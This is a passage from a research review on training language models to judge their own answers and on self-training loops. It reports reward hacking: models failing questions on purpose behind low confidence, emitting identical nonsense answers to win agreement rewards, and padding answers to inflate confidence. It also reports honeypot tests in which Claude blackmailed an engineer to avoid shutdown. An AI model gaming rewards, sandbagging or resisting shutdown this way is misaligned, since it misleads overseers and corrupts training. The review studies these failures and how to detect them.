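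The injection experiments suggest a way to find out whether a prompt could improve a model's confidence judgments. An experimenter could collect the model's answers to questions with known solutions and train a classifier to predict from the model's activations which answers are wrong. If, on new questions, the classifier separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, the model has information that its reports leave out. The experimenter could then test whether the reports include more of that information after the model reads a document about introspection than after it reads filler text. If the classifier does no better than the stated confidence, there is less reason to expect a prompt to help, and the model may need further training or an outside check.

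## Training the prompted skill into the model

A prompt improves a model's self-judgment only while the prompt is present. Developers can give a successor the same prompt, but the successor then gets the same help as its predecessor and inherits no improvement. For a successor to judge itself better without the prompt, training has to put the prompt's effect into the weights. Developers can train a model to copy what it does when prompted, or reward accurate self-judgment without specifying how the model should achieve it.

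### Copying the prompted model

The usual way to copy a prompt's effect is context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes. In its simplest form:

1. Give the model a set of questions together with the prompt, and collect its answers.
2. Delete the prompt from each record.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the same answers to the questions alone.

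The 2021 paper writes the training objective as

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is the text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. Training therefore pushes the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have a different effect, because the model would learn to write text like the prompt.

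The model can also learn to answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the model reads instructions and writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the training examples keep only the question and the final answer. This is risky for self-judgment, because a model that arrived at "40% confident" by checking its work has to learn to produce that figure without writing the check. If the figure depended on the written check, the model may learn only what such figures usually look like, which could improve its calibration without improving its sensitivity.

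*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead has the model in training write the answers, without the prompt. A teacher model that has the prompt supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next fragment of text. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the model learns from text it would actually produce, including its mistakes.

All these versions train a model to imitate the prompted model, so even perfect distillation would only match it. To surpass it, developers have to improve the prompted model's outputs before training on them, or prompt the new model and distil again. The 2021 paper mentions repeated distillation only as future work.

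### Training on written-out deliberation

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) names standing safety instructions as prime candidates for context distillation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a similar procedure to try to stop Claude from misbehaving in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of trials, averaged over three kinds of honeypot.

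The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the model had behaved well. The misalignment rate fell to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, again kept the well-behaved ones, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the model's values and ethics, whereas the earlier ones often ignored the temptation. The best version of the instructions reduced the rate to 3%.

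Both sets of transcripts showed good behaviour, so the difference in results probably came from how the model explained itself. But the instructions may also have changed other things about the responses, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the deliberation.

A dataset with no honeypots, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, was even more efficient. About 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. Claude drafted each response, reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), and rewrote the response. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%.

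This is a rare case in which a model's revision of its own output clearly improved the model trained on it. But Claude had a written standard to compare its draft with, so the revision didn't rely on self-judgment alone. The figures also measure only how often the trained model took the unethical option, and that rate could fall without the model getting any better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

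### Rewarding accurate self-knowledge

Park and colleagues train self-judgment directly, using the test in which a model answers a trivia question in one conversation and says whether it knows the answer in another. Standard training traces how each weight affected one output, which is awkward when the score depends on two separate conversations. They therefore use an evolution strategy, which they call ESMA:

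1. Make many copies of the model, adding small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Ask every copy both questions.
3. Give one point for a right answer and one point if the claim to know or not know matches the result.
4. Move the original weights toward the changes in the high-scoring copies and away from those in the low-scoring ones.
5. Repeat with the new weights.

The researchers applied this to seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The models' type-2 d′, which measures how well "yes, I know" separates right answers from wrong ones, started between 0.04 and 0.90 and finished between 0.88 and 1.02. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, went from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so greater accuracy can't explain its gain. Accuracy rose in the other models, by as much as 15.5 points, which makes their gains harder to interpret.

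Very different models finished close together, which is a discouraging sign for compounding. The training seems to raise weak models to a common level, and the model that started at 0.90 gained only 0.05. But Park and colleagues point out that a high score is harder to improve, and the same model's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

They also tried each half of the reward alone on the smallest model. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy to 44.2%, but d′ reached just 0.24, so getting better at the task barely improved self-judgment. Rewarding only matching claims led the model to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and then truthfully report that it didn't know. A lower learning rate prevented this, but accuracy still fell to 35.7%.

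The combined reward removes the advantage of failing on purpose. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, claiming to know earns 2*p* points on average, and claiming not to know earns 1 point whether the answer is right or wrong. The model does best by claiming to know whenever *p* is above 50%, and a deliberate mistake never earns more than an honest attempt. But when *p* is below 50%, the model does best by claiming not to know, and it then earns the same 1 point whether it tries or fails on purpose.

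Training for related goals improved d′ much less. A method that trains calibration cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5 3B from 73 points to 2, but raised d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, succeeded by its own measure but lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24.

### Confidence rewards and how models exploit them

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to state a confidence figure. An obvious reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed:

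reward = −(*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a chance *p* of being right does best by stating *c* = *p*, which earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. So far this encourages honesty. But the average reward is highest, at zero, when the model is certain of the outcome, and any model can make itself certain of being wrong. It only has to write nonsense and report a confidence near zero.

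Damani and colleagues proposed adding a point for a right answer. The average reward for an honest model is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which always rises with *p*, so the model earns more by trying to answer correctly. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%.

| Reward | 90% chance of being right | 60% chance | 30% chance | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
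|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| One point minus the penalty | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One point minus double the penalty | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

With the double penalty, a model should try to answer questions it has a good chance of getting right and deliberately fail the rest. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn to do this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on two math datasets and two versions of a reading task. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four.

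The double penalty produced more selective failures, with larger relative losses in accuracy on harder questions. In one reading task, some source texts had been removed, which made certain questions much harder. On that task, the model answered 53.0% of easy questions correctly, compared with 62.7% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Its accuracy was 23.2% instead of 42.5% on medium questions, and 9.6% instead of 21.0% on hard ones. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a reader could easily take for honesty about its limits.

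Models don't always exploit an incentive. The same double penalty drove accuracy to nearly zero on one math dataset but barely changed it on the other, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

The single penalty and a scaled-down logarithmic reward both kept accuracy close to that of the model rewarded only for right answers. In the logarithmic reward, the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. In theory, a model could still exploit this reward when its chance of being right is below about 0.5%, so Tan and colleagues suggest clipping confidence to between 0.5% and 99.5%. Another reward that met their conditions for removing the incentive to fail still cut accuracy on easy questions in the harder math dataset from 53% to 33%.

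Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, saw the same kind of exploitation when they trained a model in two stages, first for right answers and then only for confidence. The model outputs its confidence before its answer. When it was asked for the value of *x* that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (*x*, −1) parallel, which is −2, it gave a confidence of 0.003 and then responded that it needed more context.

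CoCA trains a model to answer questions and state its confidence at the same time, but rewards the two separately. The model answers each question several times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its stated confidence. CoCA checks the answers against an answer key, whereas some other methods rely on agreement among the answers. The confidence reward changes only the probabilities of the words that state the confidence, and the correctness reward changes only those of the words in the answer, so the model gets no direct confidence reward for writing a worse answer.

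A model can also express doubt in words. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback during training makes models express this doubt more faithfully. If "faithfully" means the same as it did in *MetaFaith*, this gain doesn't show that a model got better at spotting its mistakes.

### Training for self-correction

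A model that judges its confidence well may still revise its answers badly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that trains models to revise their answers. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. During training, the attempts are scored using an answer key or a set of tests, but the model doesn't see the result before it revises.

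Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections had worked less well, partly because the mistakes in those examples differed from the ones the trained model made. Models also tended to learn to make almost no changes to their first answer. SCoRe's first stage therefore improves second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On competition math, revision lowered the original model's accuracy but raised the trained model's.

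The bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then fix it, so anyone using such a reward should check that first answers haven't become worse. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this problem but may not teach useful revision, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results on changes of mind suggest.

### Which gains transfer

Park and colleagues trained the models only on English trivia questions, then tested them on other data without further training. The table shows type-2 d′ for Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA and after GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same question.

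| Test | Original | ESMA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the training task | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| FreebaseQA, similar trivia | 0.27 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| NQ Open, factual questions | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| WebQuestions, factual questions | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Factual questions in Spanish | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Factual questions in Korean | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Factual questions in Chinese | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
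| School science | 0.25 | 0.39 | not tested |

The gains carried over well to other factual questions in English but much less to science questions that need reasoning. The results in other languages are rough, because the models got at most 11% of those questions right. GRPO left accuracy on the training task almost unchanged, so its gain there is clearer evidence of better self-judgment than ESMA's. ESMA also helped when a single prompt let the model reply "I don't know", a format not used in ESMA training. The 3B model's choice to answer or decline then matched its ability 78% of the time, up from 60%.

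Park and colleagues tested whether models were only recognizing familiar subjects by teaching the smallest model facts about invented events and then running ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But they had taught it only half of the question-and-answer pairs, and it got about half of the questions right. If the test included both halves, the model could have done well by recognizing questions it had seen.

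Li and colleagues trained on math and tested on programming and factual questions. These are the AUROC figures for their 7-billion-weight model:

| Source of the confidence score | Math | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's statement | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Separate model that reads the question | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Classifier that reads activations | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
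| CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The separate predictors did best on math but lost most of their advantage elsewhere, probably because they had learned what hard math problems look like. CoCA's ranking held up, though its calibration error rose from 10 points on math to 26 on factual questions. Applying one combined reward to the whole response, instead of separate rewards, made transfer worse. The AUROC was about the same on math, but on programming it was 0.52 instead of 0.74.

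Anthropic's work on conduct shows a similar risk. Training on honeypots brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the advice data gave better results on a broader assessment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout.

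According to Liu and colleagues' survey, it is still unclear whether self-judgment in language models is one general skill or several narrow ones. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) supports the view that there are several, at least for models trained on that task. The best-supported gain so far is that models get better at recognizing which factual questions they can answer.

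That skill is of limited use for choosing training data. Both ESMA and CoCA train the model to make a judgment without seeing its answer. This judgment can help decide which questions to send to a person or a stronger model, but it doesn't reflect errors in a particular answer, so it helps little in picking the best of several answers to the same question.

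## Using a model's own judgments to train the next version

Self-training depends on whether a model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a large set.
2. The model judges every answer.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the answers it approved, or use its judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning.
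4. The updated model writes and judges the next set of answers.

Early methods differed in what judged the model's responses. STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues (2022), used an answer key. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question and trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced later that year, a model criticized and revised its responses using a written list of principles. It then used such principles to choose the better of two responses, and those choices supplied the reward for further training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), the model graded its own responses and learned to prefer those it graded higher.

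### From better judgments to better data

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. It approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its training data are 82% right. If a better prompt cuts wrongful approvals to 20%, the model keeps 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and the data are 87% right. In general, let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *H* the share of right answers that the model approves, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

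share of kept answers that are right = *aH* / (*aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

*H* and *F* also determine type-2 d′, which rises from 1.81 to 2.12 in this example, so the better prompt improved the model's self-judgment. But a stricter threshold can also clean the data, as the cautious prompt did in the earlier example, so an experimenter comparing two prompts should make each keep the same number of answers.

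Approval rates of 90% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones are optimistic. Most of the models in Park and colleagues' tests had a d′ of about 1 or less, although they were judging what they knew without seeing an answer. At a d′ of 1, a model that approves 70% of its right answers also approves 32% of its wrong ones, and 77% of the answers it approves are right.

Even when the data improve, the successor's accuracy may rise by much less, because the filter may mostly be removing hard questions. Suppose the model always gets 60 of the 100 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong. With the same approval rates, 82% of the answers it keeps are right, but none of those right answers are to the 40 questions it misses. Training on them would leave its accuracy on the full set at about 60%. Cao and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk, since Claude Sonnet's confidence varied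 far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem.

The wrong answers that pass the filter are a further cost, because fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat them.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the value of a model's judgments from the effects of training on them. They define the generation-verification gap as

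gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*_g)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the model that judges them, and *J* is the answers' average score, such as the share that are right. The judge gives each answer a score *û*_g, and *w* turns that score into a weight, such as 1 to keep the answer or 0 to discard it. The gap is the improvement in *J* from selecting among the answers, before any training. In self-training, *f* and *g* are the same model.

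The formula selects among the answers to each question and then averages over the same set of questions, so dropping hard questions doesn't count as an improvement. The model that always gets the same 40 questions wrong has a gap of zero, even though its kept data look 22 points better. The gap is positive only if answers to the same question vary in quality and the judge tends to prefer the better ones.

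If *ε* is the largest error that training makes in reproducing the selected answers' average score, then

gain in the successor's score ≥ gap − *ε*.

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. They used several generations of Qwen, Llama and Yi models, all before post-training. One judging prompt asked for "Correct" or "Incorrect" and used the probability of "Correct" as the score. Others had the model reason first and then give a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10, or compare answers in pairs as in a knockout tournament.

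On school and competition math, medium and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned before judging. With nearly every method, the smallest models had no gap, although they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap, which divides each question's gain by its room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

On 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, and that checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. ESMA improved self-judgment mainly on factual questions, so its gains may do little for self-training.

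Sudoku should be an easier case, because checking a finished grid takes much less work than solving one. The researchers tested models on 288 4-by-4 puzzles, and only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion weights, had a substantial gap. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selection raised that by 17 points. The 7-billion-weight version solved 2.1% and had no gap. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked math during training but little checked Sudoku. So a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models of the same size may do better.

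The judging prompt made a large difference for some models. For Qwen2 1.5B, the gap was 1.3 points when the model reasoned before giving a verdict, 5.3 points when the researchers used the probability of "Correct", and 7.7 points when an answer also had to get a high mark out of 10. This is good evidence that a better judging prompt can improve the training data, though requiring two approvals also makes the filter stricter. For Qwen2 72B, the three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and combining them gave 3.7.

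The researchers then trained four Qwen1.5 models on the school math answers the models had approved, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. When the 7-billion-weight model judged answers by the probability of "Correct", the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

Part of the reason may be a loss of variety. After several rounds, the 7-billion-weight model was more likely to get a question right in a few attempts, but less likely to get it right at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues think the model rejects rare correct answers and so settles on wrong answers to some questions. In a separate experiment, a fixed judge's gap shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. A successor therefore needs a better judge than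 its predecessor did just to keep the gap the same.

Accuracy after training can also overstate the value of self-judgment. In the first round, the two smaller Qwen1.5 models improved by more than their gap. They had learned to put their answers in the required format, so the scoring program accepted more of them.

### Agreement as the reward

Reinforcement learning can use a majority vote, which is simpler than a written verdict. The model answers a question many times, and the training program rewards every answer that matches the most common one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for math. They used three sets of training problems without answer keys and sampled 32 answers per problem. They then compared the model with a version trained on the correct answers, using recent competition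 problems that neither had trained on.

Training on agreement roughly doubled the original model's accuracy at best. With two of the training sets, it worked as well as training on the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the model reached about 75% of the final score achieved by training on the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers continued to improve.

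After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and the number 1. This was the easiest way to earn the reward, because identical answers always agree with each other. Raising the training score without doing the task better is called reward hacking. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar but hypothetical example, in which a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every math problem.

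Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by also basing the reward on the model's reasoning. Their reward favours answers that the model rates as likely at most intermediate steps and doesn't abandon late in the reasoning. On 500 competition math problems, a small Qwen model trained this way scored 68.2%, compared with 67.8% when the reward used agreement alone and 67.4% for a standard method that used the correct answers. These differences are too small to show that the new reward is better.

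### Confidence as the reward

Intuitor, a method described in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for being confident whether or not it is right, unlike a calibration reward. It calculates confidence from the probabilities the model gives to possible next fragments of text at each step. The score is low when many fragments are about equally likely and high when a few are much more likely than the rest. Training samples several answers to each problem and makes the more confident ones more probable.

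They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 math problems with three different rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two math tests and two programming tests.

| Test | Original | Correct answers | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Competition math | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Writing programs | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Predicting a program's output | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

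The confidence reward did slightly worse on math but better on programming, even though the model had trained only on math. One possible reason is that the confidence reward is based on the whole response, including the reasoning, while the other two rewards are based only on the final answer.

Some of these gains probably come from better formatting and more coherent text. For example, the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school math, but it had been responding to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of this increase doesn't reflect new mathematical ability.

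Zhao and colleagues also report that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in the model trained with Intuitor. This is one of the few signs that a successor trained on its own judgments might judge itself better. Higher accuracy can't explain the Intuitor model's advantage over the model trained on correct answers, since the Intuitor model was slightly less accurate on the problems they used. But they tested only competition math, and they measured self-judgment with the same confidence score they had used as the reward.

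The researchers observed reward hacking when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the confidence scores. After about 100 steps, the model in training began adding an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of each answer. This raised the response's average confidence, while accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the scores came from the current version of the model, and the researchers concluded that updating the judge prevents this kind of exploitation.

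Later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested both rewards on Qwen and Llama models with math, science and graph problems. Under prolonged training, models rewarded for confidence collapsed in every setting. Rewarding agreement helped only the models specialized for math. A general Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

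### Why training stops helping

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence have the same basic effect. They make the answers the model already prefers more probable. For agreement, if the most common answer has probability *p*, training on a fixed reward moves it toward

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*),

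where *k* is greater than 1 and is larger when training lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If *k* is 2 and the model makes the full move each time, the wrong answer rises to 67%, 80% and then 89%, while the right answer falls to 27%, 16% and 9%. If the right answer had been the more common one, it would have risen in the same way. Actual training makes smaller moves, but in the same direction.

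If the most common answers never change, accuracy on the training questions approaches the share of questions for which the original model's most common answer was right. Self-training of this kind therefore mostly teaches a model to give in one attempt the answer it could already have found by choosing its most common answer over many attempts.

He and colleagues checked this by training a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 math problems, with a confidence-based reward. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of the answer it had started with, whether right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

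Training on some questions can still change the model's answers to others. When the researchers trained the model on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong, it began to answer two different problems correctly. But those were the same two problems where it had switched to the right answer in the earlier test, so they may have been unusually easy to improve. The result also suggests that some gains don't come from information in the judgments.

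With larger training sets, almost every setting that He and colleagues tried eventually reduced accuracy. Their most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The form of collapse depended on the reward:

| Reward | How it can rise without better answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | Giving the same answer more often | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Confidence, as in Intuitor | Favouring a few next fragments more strongly | Slow loss of accuracy |
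| Probability of the whole response | Writing less | Very short answers |
| Low average uncertainty per fragment | Repeating predictable text | Long, repetitive answers |

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. If each fragment has a probability of 99%, a response of 10 fragments has a probability of about 90%, and one of 100 fragments about 37%. A model rewarded for this probability can therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging over fragments removes the penalty on length, but lets the model raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict.

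Wrong judgments alone don't seem to explain the collapse. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on answer keys after replacing some right answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains on math and science with up to 70% wrong, while Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong.

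These labels stayed the same throughout training, whereas the labels in an agreement reward change with the model. As the model becomes more uniform, its answers agree more often and its reward rises, even if the answers are getting worse. This difference may matter more than the number of errors at the start, so raising the share of right answers in the training data from 82% to 87% might barely affect the successor. But filtering answers for fine-tuning is a different method, so the effect of that improvement would need its own test.

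### Checks that prevent or delay collapse

The most dependable protection is a verifier that doesn't change with the model. A program can run tests on code, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof. For some calculus problems, a program can check a proposed solution by evaluating it at several points. These checks work equally well on answers from weak and strong models. But they check only what their designers specified, so a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong.

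Without such a verifier, developers can use a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and tested the model on them as it trained. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same time as accuracy on the competition tests, so stopping there preserved most of the gain. Early stopping doesn't let the model improve further, but it requires only a few labels, which must stay out of the training data.

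They also tried fixing the labels in advance. The original model voted on an answer to every problem, and training used those answers throughout. This was more stable than updating the votes and produced similar accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that a frozen judge was easier to exploit, but their judge gave a new score to whatever the model wrote, so the model could find text that raised the score. A fixed answer is much harder to exploit, because adding text doesn't make a different answer match it.

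Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most often, accuracy didn't collapse during three passes through the data. It reached about the same level as training on the full set with correct answers. The model's answers already agreed so often on these problems that it had little reward left to gain, and the researchers warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

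He and colleagues also found that the model remained stable for 600 steps when it trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. They think a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems. The method is therefore better suited to adapting a model to one small set of questions than to producing a much better successor.

A model can sometimes verify its own answers if they are easy enough to check. He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then used a separate prompt to judge whether the solution reached the target, and that verdict was the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. This method did much better than rewarding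 the model for low uncertainty.

The version of Qwen3 1.7B without instruction training improved with only one of the two judging prompts the researchers tried. The version with instruction training improved with both, rising from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. This is the most direct evidence that a self-judgment prompt can affect what a model learns from its own verdicts. However, it comes from a single type of arithmetic puzzle, and a short program could have checked the solutions without error.

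Preparing a model before self-training may also help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, agreement rewards didn't improve the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B. They did improve the base version after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning, and the gains were larger if the researchers had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of additional mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The worked solutions came from outside the self-training loop, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers, so the model was no longer relying on its own judgments alone.

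### Warning signs

A short trial proposed by He and colleagues is meant to predict which models will benefit from reinforcement learning. They reward each model for agreement among its own answers, using settings that speed up collapse, and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point tended to gain more from later training on correct answers. The trials used 5.6 times less text than the full training. The researchers say their method needs no correct answers, but checking whether a reward is accurate does require them, so anyone without labels would need another sign of collapse.

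During a longer run, several changes should prompt a developer to stop and inspect the outputs:

- The model's reward rises while its accuracy on held-out questions stays flat or falls.
- The reward jumps suddenly and the model moves sharply away from its original behaviour. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, both happened as accuracy collapsed.
- The reward reaches its maximum early. Rahman and colleagues found that models whose reward rose slowly learned more that carried over to new problems.
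- Answers suddenly become much shorter, much longer or more repetitive.
- Unrelated questions start to receive the same final answer.
- The model gets more questions right on the first attempt, but fewer right at least once in many attempts.

Developers can spot changes in length, repetition and identical answers without any labels. A rising reward is harder to interpret because it can rise whether training is going well or badly, and developers can tell which only by checking the model's accuracy against held-out answers. If accuracy has fallen, they can go back to the saved version that scored highest and test it on a second held-out set, because choosing the best of many versions on one small set overstates its accuracy.

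## Testing whether gains compound and what successors inherit

Returning to the best saved version limits the harm from a bad round of self-training, but it doesn't show whether good rounds build on one another. Experimenters have to run several generations and compare the gains to find out. They also have to check what else each model passes on, since a successor can inherit more than the skill its developers meant to improve.

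### Estimating the gain ratio

If the first gain is 10 points and the gain ratio *r* is constant, the total gain is *T* = 10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … Multiplying the series by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *rT* = *T* − 10. When *r* is below 1, this gives the earlier formula, *T* = 10 / (1 − *r*). After four generations, a loop with *r* = 0.5 has achieved 94% of its 20-point total, while one with *r* = 0.9 has achieved only 34% of its 100-point total. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no mathematical limit, although a shortage of computing power or data could still limit it in practice.

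One successful round reveals almost nothing about *r*, because the first gain is 10 points in every case. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises its own instructions, skills and notes while the underlying model stays fixed. The share of new tasks it completed in full on a benchmark of legal work rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. These are large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the gains were growing or shrinking along the way.

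Two rounds usually give only a rough estimate of *r*. Suppose a model scores 50%, its successor 60% and the next successor 66%. The gains are 10 and 6 points, so the estimated ratio is 0.6. If the experimenter measured each score on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0 to 1.2, so the loop could have stopped or could be accelerating. With 10,000 questions per score, the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 0.8, but the total gain it implies still ranges from about 17 to 48 points. Training results also vary randomly, so the experimenter should repeat the whole sequence several times.

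The ratio also depends on the scale. If accuracy goes from 60% to 80% to 90%, the gains are 20 and 10 points, and the ratio is 0.5. But each generation also halves the number of errors, so the ratio is 1 on a scale that counts halvings. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results.

Even an exact ratio doesn't explain why gains shrink. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how better systems contribute more to research while further progress becomes harder as capability advances. A ratio of 0.8 could therefore mean that the successor is no better at making improvements, or that it is better but faces harder problems. To tell which, an experimenter can give the old and new improvers the same starting system and resources. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires this comparison for any claim that a system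 has become better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly requires the successor to make a comparable improvement with less work or a larger one with the same work.

### A mathematical model of the plateau

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-training with two quantities. The solver uncertainty *U*_s measures how improbable the model finds its ordinary answers, and the verifier uncertainty *U*_v measures the same for answers the model has selected. Lower uncertainty is better. To select an answer, the model writes several, scores them, discards those with low scores, and keeps the remaining one it finds most probable. It then trains on the selected answers.

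The gap between the two, *G* = *U*_s − *U*_v, drives the improvement in both:

d*U*_s/d*t* = −α*E*

d*U*_v/d*t* = −β*E*

*E* ≈ *kG* − *b*

Here *t* counts rounds of generating and training, α and β set how quickly the solver and verifier improve, and *k* and *b* describe how strongly the gap drives them. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β and the gap shrinks:

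*G*(*t*) ≈ (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) e^(−*k*(α − β)*t*) + *b*/*k*

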